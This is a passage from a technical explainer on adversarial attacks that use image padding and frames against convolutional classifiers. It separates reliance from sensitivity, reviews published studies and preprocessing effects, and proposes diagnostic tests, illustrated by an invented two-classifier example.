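where $k$ is the number of neurons active for the image in question. The bound grows with the share of the input that is padding. The researchers also prove that a single direction of change can flip the answer for any image, although how far the attacker has to go depends on the image.

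That proof requires many more unused inputs than neurons. With 6,000 padding inputs, it covers networks with only about a dozen hidden neurons, though Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their technique. They leave convolutional networks for future work.

They show that smaller initial weights or weight decay can reduce the sensitivity. Weight decay multiplies each unused weight by $(1-\eta\lambda)$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, 50,000 steps would leave 8% of the initial weight, and the attack on the linear model would move the logit by about 0.12 instead of 1.5. In an experiment on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights made a network harder to attack in the unused directions but had almost no effect on attacks in the directions the data occupied.

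In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object that leftover initial weights can't be the main cause, because their contribution disappears once the network fully converges. In their own model, each cluster of images has a small random offset in the extra dimensions, so training does shape the weights on those dimensions. But the offset differs between clusters, and every cluster has one label, so the extra inputs carry some information about the class. These inputs are more like padding that varies with the photograph than a constant black band.

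In a direct test of constant padding, adding a three-pixel grey border to 28×28 images of handwritten digits increased the number of inputs from 784 to 1,156, and convolutional networks trained on the padded images were easier to attack. However, the attacker could change the whole image, so the result doesn't show that the padding was the weak point. The border also added a sharp edge against the digits' black background.

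Removing unused dimensions doesn't make networks as robust as one would expect from this theory. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) attribute the remaining vulnerability partly to slow learning in directions where the data vary only a little. In their example, wing length separates most birds from insects, but a few cases require checking for a beak. Because this feature varies less, the network takes longer to learn to use it fully. Until it does, it can classify every image correctly and still have a decision boundary that small changes to an image can cross.

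Unused dimensions also can't explain all adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work that found adversarial examples within the region the data occupy.

### How a convolutional network responds to a frame

Most image classifiers have no separate weights for the padding. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so the filters that process the padding were trained on the content of photographs. The network's sensitivity to the padding can therefore come from what it learned about objects, rather than from weights that training left at their random initial values.

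The last steps of a typical network show how much influence a frame can have. For a 224×224 input, a ResNet-50 ends with a 7×7 grid of cells, each holding a list of feature values $h_i$. Global average pooling averages the cells, which gives the score for class $c$ as

$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} w_c \cdot h_i$$

Every cell counts equally in the average, and 24 of the 49 cells are in the outer ring. A frame that covers 2% of the pixels therefore borders cells that supply 49% of the average. If the frame is added outside the photograph, the grid grows to 8×8, and 28 of the 64 cells, or 44%, are in the outer ring.

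In the example below, a frame changes the answer without affecting the evidence for the correct class. Each number is one cell's contribution $w_c \cdot h_i$ before averaging.

| Class | 25 inner cells | 24 outer cells | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier, with or without the frame | 8 each | 2 each | 5.1 |
| Maypole, without the frame | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maypole, with the frame | 0 | 12 each | 5.9 |

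The frame makes "maypole" the top class, although the inner cells still favour "terrier" as strongly as before. The network could have learned its "maypole" weights entirely from photographs with ribbons in the middle. The last layer applies the same weights to every cell, so it can't give the border a special weight. A network can still learn a border cue in its earlier layers, where convolutional padding provides information about position, but the attack can work without one.

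The example is simplified. In a real network, each cell depends on a large part of the image, so inner cells may respond to the frame and outer cells also respond to the photograph.

The pattern in the frame doesn't have to look like the target class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can raise one feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it. If 200 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05 and the attacker activates each by 0.1, the target feature's activation rises by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.

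In small artificial networks, more overlap between features made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. The evidence for a real ResNet-18 is only indirect, because nobody can yet set the amount of overlap in such a network. If overlap also makes real networks easier to attack, a frame could produce the answer "maypole" through features that have little to do with maypoles or borders.

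### Four combinations of reliance and sensitivity

The difference between reliance and sensitivity can be written as two measurements. Let $f_c(x,p)$ be the probability of class $c$ for photograph $x$ with padding $p$. Sensitivity is the largest change an attacker can cause with any padding from a permitted set $A$:

$$S(x) = \max_{p' \in A} \left|f_c(x,p') - f_c(x,p)\right|$$

For reliance, the replacement has to be padding that occurs naturally. If $p'$ is the ordinary padding of another randomly chosen image, the average change is

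$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p'}\left|f_c(x,p') - f_c(x,p)\right|$$

When every image has the same padding, $p'$ always equals $p$, so $R$ is zero however large $S$ is. When $R$ is above zero, the model responds to natural variation in the padding, which could help or harm its accuracy. An attacker who can use any natural padding can always cause a change at least as large as the average, so reliance implies sensitivity unless the attack's rules exclude the relevant changes.

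All four combinations are possible:

| | Sensitive to the attack | Not sensitive to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Relies on the padding** | The aeroplane network, whose scores changed when researchers replaced its copied-edge padding | A network that infers a photograph's shape from wide black bands, if the attacker can change each value by only 8/255 |
| **Does not rely on the padding** | The linear model with zero padding and random initial weights | The same linear model with padding weights that start at zero |

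The attack might fail completely against the network that infers a photograph's shape, because a change of 8/255 leaves the black bands nearly black. A failed attack rules out reliance on the bands only if the attacker could have made the changes that matter to the network's output.

### Predictive features that are easy to change

Ilyas and colleagues offer a reason to expect sensitivity and reliance to go together. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

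$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. In their view, adversarial perturbations work largely by changing such features, which networks use because they help classify ordinary images.

To test whether adversarial perturbations are meaningless quirks of one network, researchers changed training images slightly so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the wrong class. A picture of a horse might be labelled as the next class on the list while still looking like a horse. The researchers trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the perturbations were only quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs.

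*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication on CIFAR-10 in which the new network reached 62.0% accuracy when the wrong labels were random and 33.4% when every label moved to the next class. Guessing would give 10%. The second result is lower but more convincing, because the training set consistently paired each kind of visible object with the same wrong label.

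Constant padding can't contain a useful feature in this sense, because it is the same for every image. An attack on it must therefore work another way. It might exploit random weights, as in the linear model, or features the network learned from photographs and now detects in the padding. Ilyas and colleagues could be right that the attack exploits a useful feature in a convolutional network, but the feature would be useful because of what it detects inside photographs.

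Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, argues that the definition is empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all real data. Padding provides an easy example. Take a robust feature $f$ and two padding values $a$ and $b$ that are always zero, and define

$$f'(x) = f(x) + 100(a - b)$$

On ordinary images $f'$ equals $f$, so it is equally useful. But raising $a$ or $b$ by 8/255 changes $f'$ by more than 3, which is enough to reverse its correlation with the label. $f'$ therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though its usefulness comes entirely from $f$ and its non-robustness entirely from the padding.

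Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such combinations but reply that these can't explain the results of their experiment. If the attack had changed only the useless part, the new network would have learned to associate the useful part with the wrong labels and would have failed on ordinary photographs.

Nakkiran also made adversarial examples that do behave like quirks of one network, by optimising them to fool one ResNet-18 but not a group of others trained from different random weights. Ordinary attacks caused the intended mistake in a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for his. A network trained on his examples, labelled with the intended wrong classes, classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly.

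In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agree that such examples exist and say they never meant to rule them out. They describe the disagreement as one of "sensitivity vs reliance". Their example of pure sensitivity is a classifier with a large weight on a feature that doesn't help it classify natural images. This is very similar to the linear model with blank padding.

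Crawford and colleagues estimated how often successful perturbations exploit quirks of the attacked network rather than features that several networks share. They attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured how much each successful perturbation changed the combined output of four copies trained from different random initial weights. When perturbations were limited to 1/255, 64% had little effect on the copies, which suggests that they exploited quirks of the attacked network. That share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, so larger perturbations of whole images mostly exploit shared features.

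The linear model would give the opposite result at 8/255, since an attack made on one copy barely affects a second. In a convolutional network, an attack on the padding could transfer between copies because they learned similar features from the photographs. Transfer is therefore evidence that the copies share features, but not that they both rely on the border.

Other critics question how useful the non-robust features are. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint robust features in the perturbations could explain at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on images built to contain only non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, ordinary training with labels gave 65% of the accuracy it gives on normal images.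 The figure was 7% for contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. They conclude that such features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers. A frame might work the same way, by repeating a fragment of texture that is good evidence for a class when it appears on an object. The network's mistake would then be to respond to the fragment anywhere in the image, rather than to have learned that borders predict the class.

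### Whether an attacker can reach the padding

An experimenter working on the prepared input can change any value in it, including padding the system added. Someone who uploads a photograph usually can't edit the padding directly, because the software adds it after the upload. If the fill is constant, the uploader can affect only the padding's width and position, by changing the photograph's shape.

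Padding with copied edges gives the uploader more control. In the worked example of a 500×375 photograph, the top and bottom rows of the resized picture determine all 35 rows of padding. Changing those two rows therefore changes 37 of the 227 rows the network receives, although the padding can only contain vertical stripes.

Żołna and colleagues describe an uploader who adds a frame to a forbidden video to get it past a website's filter. The website treats the frame as part of the picture and may resize or crop it. In their tests, they added frames to pictures already the right size for the network, and they didn't test cropping.

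PyTorch's usual preprocessing would remove their frames, because its central crop cuts 16 of 256 pixels, or 6.25%, from each end of the shorter side. A four-pixel frame around a 224×224 picture would be about 4.4 pixels wide after scaling, so none of it would reach the network. A frame around a square picture would have to cover more than 23% of the whole image for any of it to remain after the crop.

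Padding added after the attack can also weaken it. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) describes a system that places a 330×330 image at random in one of the four possible positions in a 331×331 input. Perturbations from iterative attacks, which refine the change over many steps, often stopped working when the position changed, though those from one-step attacks still transferred well. Li and colleagues, whose TTP method uses padding to detect attacks on CLIP, found that moderate padding worked best, because very wide padding also disturbed the features of unaltered images.

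In all these cases, an attacker cannot change convolutional padding, because the network creates it during the calculation. The attacker can change only the image pixels next to it.

### How padding enlarges the attacker's budget

A limit such as 8/255 applies to each value separately, so every padded pixel that the attacker may change adds to the total change allowed. In the worked example, the padding adds 7,945 pixels to the photograph's 43,584, an increase of 18%. If all 23,835 colour values in that padding were zeros with random weights, as in the linear model, the attack could move the logit by about 6 instead of 1.5.

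Comparing a network that pads with one that crops is therefore unfair if both attacks have the same limit per value. An ℓ2 limit avoids this problem because it caps the total change. Haldar and colleagues found that grey borders made digit classifiers easier to attack under an ℓ2 limit too, until the effect levelled off, so the larger budget can't fully explain their result.

The choice of measure also matters when images get larger for reasons other than padding. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the average squared change per value needed to fool networks on one dataset fell by a factor of 15 as image width increased from 64 to 400 pixels. The number of pixels grew by a factor of 39, so the total squared change rose about 2.5 times. Larger images were therefore easier to attack when measured by average change per value, but harder when measured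 by total change. The paper leaves open whether this was due to the geometry of large inputs, the data or the networks.

Frame attacks usually have no limit on colour. If the attacker in the linear model could set the 6,000 padding values anywhere between 0 and 1, the logit could move by about 24. A result from such an attack isn't comparable with one from an attack limited to 8/255, even if both change the same pixels.

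### How to word the finding

The table gives wordings that common results from padding attacks do and don't support.

| Result | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised padding changes the predicted class | Someone who controls the padding can change the prediction | The network uses the padding to classify ordinary images |
| An optimised frame works, but a black one has little effect | The attack depends on the colours in the frame | The network has learned a link between borders and classes |
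| The heatmap moves to the border under attack | The border contributes to the wrong answer | The border contributed to the original answer |
| An attack limited to 8/255 fails | This attack found no harmful change of that size | The network ignores the padding |

Żołna and colleagues word their heatmap result carefully in this respect. They write that the network concentrates on the borders "when given adversarial input".

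A successful attack on the padding also isn't overinterpretation as Carter and colleagues define it, because the attacker changes the pixel values. Reporting it as overinterpretation would imply that the network's ordinary predictions rely on a pattern that may never have appeared in its training data.

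## Tests that separate use of the border from preprocessing artefacts

A frame attack may succeed because the classifier uses the padding on ordinary images, because it responds to optimised colours anywhere in the input, or because the experimenter skipped the system's real preprocessing. The six tests below help to tell these explanations apart, though none is enough alone.

### Training a classifier on the padding alone

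The experimenter deletes the photograph from every training image, trains a new classifier on the remaining padding, and tests it on padding from new images. If the new classifier does no better than guessing, the padding probably holds no class information that a network of that kind could learn. If it does better, the padding does hold such information, but the original classifier may not use it.

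To separate the effect of the padding's colours from that of its width, the experimenter can make all the bands equally wide before training. The experimenter can also train a second classifier on only the height and width of each photograph, and its accuracy shows how well shape alone predicts the class.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on whole backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and removed the objects. Networks trained on the backgrounds classified roughly 40% to 50% of images correctly, with or without the objects, compared with 11% for guessing.

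Xiao and colleagues also tested networks trained on complete photographs. When copies of the background covered the object's rectangle, a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 43.6%, while one pretrained on ImageNet scored 17.8%. Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in how accurately they classify images from the same backgrounds. The researchers looked at whether the number of classes or the amount of training data explained the difference, but found no evidence for either.

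Deleting an object can leave its outline behind. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), which deals with identifying individual jaguars by their coats, avoids this by inpainting, in which an image generator fills the hole with plausible scenery. The paper then measures reliance on the background as

$$\text{BG/FG} = \frac{\text{mAP}(\text{inpainted background})}{\text{mAP}(\text{foreground only})}$$

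where mAP, mean average precision, measures how well the model ranks pictures of the right jaguar above the others. A low ratio means that the background alone is of little use to the model.

### Exchanging padding between classes

The experimenter replaces each photograph's padding with padding from an image of another class, pairing images of the same shape so that the bands stay the same width. As a control, the experimenter repeats the swap with padding from a different image of the same class. Both swaps create an unnatural seam, so the difference in accuracy between them estimates how much the classifier depends on class information in the padding.

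Xiao and colleagues used this design for backgrounds. The table shows the accuracy of their two ResNet-50s.

| Training | Original images | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Nine broad classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The ImageNet network loses 19.9 points with misleading backgrounds, but it loses 13.9 points even when the new background comes from the right class. This suggests that cutting and pasting causes much of the drop, which would seem to come entirely from misleading backgrounds without the control. Across all ten networks tested, the difference between the two losses ranged from 6 to 22 points, and the more accurate networks generally had smaller differences.

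The control is imperfect because sky-blue padding blends in better around another aeroplane than around a horse, so the seams may differ between the two exchanges. The classifier may also rely somewhat on the border even if the difference in accuracy is zero, because a clear view of the object may keep the answer correct while the confidence changes. Recording the class probabilities as well as the accuracy helps detect this reliance.

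The exchange is informative only when the padding's content varies between images.

Which wrong class a classifier predicts is also informative. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied an older kind of classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. When they added such a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". If the edit had only damaged the image, there would be no reason to expect "horse" in particular.

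Choosing the most harmful exchange turns this test into an attack. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. The most harmful insect background did this to 52% of the objects that weren't insects. The backgrounds came from real photographs, but these figures describe the worst case. Measuring ordinary reliance requires averaging over random exchanges.

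### Changing the fill, size and position

The third test changes one property of the padding at a time, without optimisation, and can reuse the replacement fills from the aeroplane experiment. If these plain changes have a large effect, the sensitivity isn't limited to optimised patterns. But the effect may occur only because the new padding is unfamiliar, so the experimenter should check whether the scores move towards the class that the fill normally accompanies.

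Testing the size and position of the bands takes more care, because widening them usually shrinks the photograph. One solution is to place a photograph 160 pixels high on a canvas of 224, first with 32 rows of padding above and 32 below, then with all 64 rows above. The photograph keeps its size and moves by 32 pixels, the spacing of a ResNet-50's final grid, so its alignment with that grid doesn't change.

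The shift still moves the object, so a lower score may come from the object's new position rather than from the padding. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that people tend to photograph objects in the centre, and that ImageNet has this bias.

Removing the background is another way to change an image without optimising the change against the classifier. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), this reduced a diffusion classifier's accuracy to 81.3%, while OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, lost almost no accuracy and scored 97.1%. A diffusion classifier picks the class description that gives an image generator the smallest error when reconstructing the picture. This error is summed over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh the object. Wide padding could have the same effect if its reconstruction error varies between class descriptions.

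### Attacking the border and the centre equally

An attack on the border is more informative when compared with an equally strong attack elsewhere in the image. If both succeed equally often, the border probably isn't unusually vulnerable. Żołna and colleagues compared frames with patches, but the attacks also differed in shape and method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location.

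A two-pixel frame on a 224×224 input has 224² − 220² = 1,776 pixels. A 42×42 square has nearly the same area, but it is compact and would often sit on the object. A three-pixel ring 151 pixels across is a closer match and also has 1,776 pixels. The ring may cover part of the object too, so the experimenter should also test a plain grey ring in the same place.

The same limit on pixel changes can restrict the padding more than the rest of the image, because black padding can only get brighter. Allowing any colour in both regions avoids this problem.

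Even with these precautions, the test measures only sensitivity, and convolutional padding alone could make the border more vulnerable.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison with random noise instead of an attack. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. They added noise either inside or outside the outline, using the same seven strengths in each region, and repeated this ten times for each of roughly 5,000 test images.

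Let $a_{fg}$ be the accuracy with noise on the foreground, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average accuracy, so the measure ranges from −1 to 1. Positive values mean that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. Accuracies of 90% with background noise and 70% with foreground noise give 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Accuracies of 60% and 40% have the same difference but give 0.2/1 = 0.2, because the largest possible difference is 1 when the average is 50%.

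Adding the same noise to every pixel gives a larger region more noise in total, so Moayeri and colleagues repeated the experiment with the total size of the noise fixed. The results were nearly the same.

On average, models were more sensitive to noise in the foreground than in the background, but adversarially trained ResNets had by far the lowest relative foreground sensitivity. Contrastive training also lowered it. It rose with noise strength in transformers but stayed fairly stable in ResNets. For ships and birds, several models were often more sensitive to noise around the object than on it.

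Moayeri and colleagues interpret a high value as greater use of the foreground. The noise test alone doesn't establish this, because ordinary backgrounds don't contain such noise, and noise outside the object can also disturb the features a network computes for the object itself. A second experiment gives their interpretation some support, because adversarially trained ResNets and a contrastively trained one lost the most accuracy when they replaced the backgrounds with grey.

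### Attacking before and after preprocessing

The fifth test needs three versions of the attack. In the first, the experimenter changes the preprocessed input directly. In the second, the experimenter makes the same change to the original file, which then goes through the real resizing, cropping and padding. In the third, the experimenter optimises the change again with all of this preprocessing included.

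If only the direct attack succeeds, an uploader probably can't exploit the weakness in this way, but the network may still be sensitive to its padding or even rely on it.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much preprocessing affects attacks that receive only the predicted class. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and recorded the average ℓ2 size of the change needed to cause a mistake, so a larger number means a weaker attack. The table shows results for HopSkipJump, one of their strongest attacks.

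| Preprocessing | Attack that ignores it | Attack that allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Central crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 by keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 by blending neighbours | 25.5 | 6.0 |

An attack that does not account for the crop wastes changes on margins that never reach the network. Across the attacks tested, this made the perturbations 8% to 16% larger. Spreading the changes evenly over the whole image would make the perturbations 14% larger, since 256/224 is about 1.14.

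The improved attack works on the prepared image first. It then looks for the smallest change to the original file that the software will turn into the attacked version. Resizing is linear, so a matrix $M$ can represent it. If $x$ is the original and $y'$ the attacked version after resizing, the solution is

$$x' = x + M^{+}(y' - Mx)$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, which selects the smallest of the many possible changes.

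With input padding, there may be no solution, because an uploader can't set each padded pixel individually. An experimenter who sets them individually may create an input that the real system could never produce.

Keeping the preprocessing secret offers little protection. Sitawarin and colleagues could identify the size of a central crop with about 52 queries on average.

Skipping preprocessing can also distort comparisons between models. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, tested perturbations made on one network against others. Restoring each target's normal preprocessing raised average accuracy under attack from 86.16% to 87.79%. The effect is small, but these perturbations covered the whole image, so most of each one remained after cropping, whereas a thin frame might be mostly removed.

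### Retraining with randomised padding

For the last test, the experimenter trains one network on images whose padding has a random fill, width and position, unrelated to class, and a second network on images with the usual padding. The experimenter then repeats the exchange test and the attacks on both networks.

If the difference in effect between same-class and other-class padding disappears, the usual training probably taught the network to use the padding. If accuracy on ordinary images also stays the same, the network didn't need that cue. If frame attacks still succeed after the difference disappears, they don't depend on the padding cue.

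Retraining produces a new network, so it can't prove what the original one used. Random padding also exposes the new network to unusual borders during training. If grey bands then change its predictions less, the cause could be that exposure, the loss of a class cue, or both.

Xiao and colleagues applied this remedy to backgrounds by training a network on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. It scored only 15% on backgrounds alone. On objects with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 points more accurate than the normally trained network, but it did worse on the original photographs.

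This loss isn't inevitable. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, inpainted the holes, and pasted the objects onto other backgrounds at random positions and sizes. They could also mix in the original photographs. With this training, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 81.1% for one version of the transformer ViT-B and from 78.3% to 78.8% for a ResNet-50, while DeiT-B stayed at 81.9%. The models also relied less on backgrounds and on objects being in the centre. The method changes several properties of the images at once, so the gains can't all be credited to weaker background cues.

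### Why attribution maps can miss padding

Two common attribution methods can give the padding a score of zero even when its colour affects the classifier's answer. One multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the class score. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image, called the baseline, to the real image, then multiplies this average by the difference between the two images.

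Suppose an image has two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Pixel $x_1$ is padding, $x_2$ belongs to the photograph, and the score for "aeroplane" is

$$z = 3 - 3x_1 + 2x_2$$

With black padding and a white photograph pixel, the score is 5. Turning the padding white lowers it to 2, while turning the photograph pixel black lowers it only to 3. The padding's colour therefore matters more, but the attribution depends on the method:

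| Method | Padding pixel | Photograph pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | −3 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | −3 × (0 − 1) = 3 | 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| Integrated gradients, mid-grey baseline | −3 × (0 − 0.5) = 1.5 | 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 |

Integrated gradients divides the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score among the pixels. An all-black baseline scores 3 here, partly because its padding is black, so the map omits those 3 points, including the padding's contribution. With a white baseline, the map can show the contribution of the black padding, but not that of white pixels in the photograph.

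*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites a proof that the methods in the first two rows give the same attributions, with a zero baseline, for any model whose output scales in proportion to its input.

Normalisation changes which padding colour gets a score of zero. Black becomes roughly −2, so gradient times input can give black padding a nonzero score, but it gives zero to padding in the dataset's average colour, which normalisation maps to zero. Integrated gradients gives zero to padding that matches the colour of its baseline.

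*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a black baseline for object recognition because a black image shows no objects. That reasoning is less convincing when black is evidence for the class. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose pixels get no credit for the answer "camera" under this baseline. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for skin cancer images because dark lesions would get almost no importance.

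*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) proposes expected gradients, which averages over many baselines taken from the dataset. The padding pixel in the example would score 1.5 if half the images had black padding and half had white, but it would still score zero if all of them had black padding. That zero would be correct as a measure of reliance, but it would not show that the network is sensitive to a change in the padding's colour.

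Maps can also miss differences between models for other reasons. Moayeri and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps overlapped with objects about equally well across models whose relative foreground sensitivity differed widely. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured how robust 326 ImageNet models were to backgrounds from other classes. Self-supervised models with only their last layer trained on ImageNet were less robust than ordinary supervised ones. Earlier research had found that the attention maps of self-supervised transformers follow objects closely, so a map that follows the object doesn't rule out dependence on the background.

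Researchers could also check the other tests by planting a cue, as Yang and colleagues do for attribution methods. This would mean training a network on images whose padding colour reveals the class, then seeing whether each test detects the cue.

### Diagnosing two classifiers

In this invented example, classifiers A and B were trained on the same photographs, with padding copied from the edge pixels. The photographs fall into ten equally common classes. An optimised two-pixel frame causes both classifiers to misclassify images. All figures in this example are accuracies on 1,000 test images.

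| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 90% | 90% |
| Optimised frame on the prepared input | 2% | 2% |
| New classifier trained on padding alone | 34% | 34% |
| Padding from another image of the same class | 88% | 89% |
| Padding from another class | 71% | 88% |
| Plain grey padding | 80% | 88% |
| Optimised ring inside the image, equal area and limits | 35% | 3% |
| Plain grey ring in the same place | 87% | 87% |
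| Frame in the uploaded file, optimised through the real preprocessing | 12% | 10% |
| Ordinary images, after retraining with random padding | 87% | 90% |
| Padding from the same class, after retraining | 87% | 89% |
| Padding from another class, after retraining | 86% | 89% |
| Optimised frame, after retraining | 4% | 3% |

The 34% is the same for both classifiers because it describes the data they share. Padding alone predicts the class much better than the 10% expected from guessing, so either classifier could have learned to use it.

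Classifier A relies on the padding. Padding from the wrong class lowers its accuracy by 17 points more than padding from the right class, far beyond the one or two points that chance could explain with 1,000 images. Retraining with random padding reduces the difference to one point. It also lowers A's accuracy on ordinary images by 3 points, roughly what the padding cue had added.

Changing the padding and retraining would fix A. Random padding is safer than a constant fill, which would leave the width of the bands as a possible cue. Switching the deployed system to grey padding without retraining would lower A's accuracy to 80%.

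If A had passed the exchange test but failed when the backgrounds of its photographs were replaced, the cue would be in the scene itself. Changing the padding would then do little, and A would need more varied training data, such as aeroplanes in hangars or the recombined images of Nauen and colleagues.

Classifier B shows almost no reliance on the padding. The exchange lowers its accuracy by one point, which could be chance, and it is as vulnerable to the ring inside the image as to the frame. It is sensitive to optimised patterns in general, so new padding wouldn't help, and its accuracy under attack was only 3% after retraining. B needs robustness training on freshly optimised attacks, at the border and elsewhere, because training on frames alone might leave it vulnerable to the ring.

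Random padding doesn't protect A from frames either, and the frame in an uploaded file still fools both classifiers. If hostile uploads are a realistic threat, A needs robustness training as well. That training should come after the change of padding, not instead of it, because the adversarially trained ResNets that Moayeri and colleagues tested were relatively more sensitive to backgrounds than ordinary ones. Hesse and colleagues found that adversarially trained models were less accurate on ordinary images and that their accuracy varied more across classes. Both classifiers would therefore need the exchange test and an ordinary accuracy test again afterwards.
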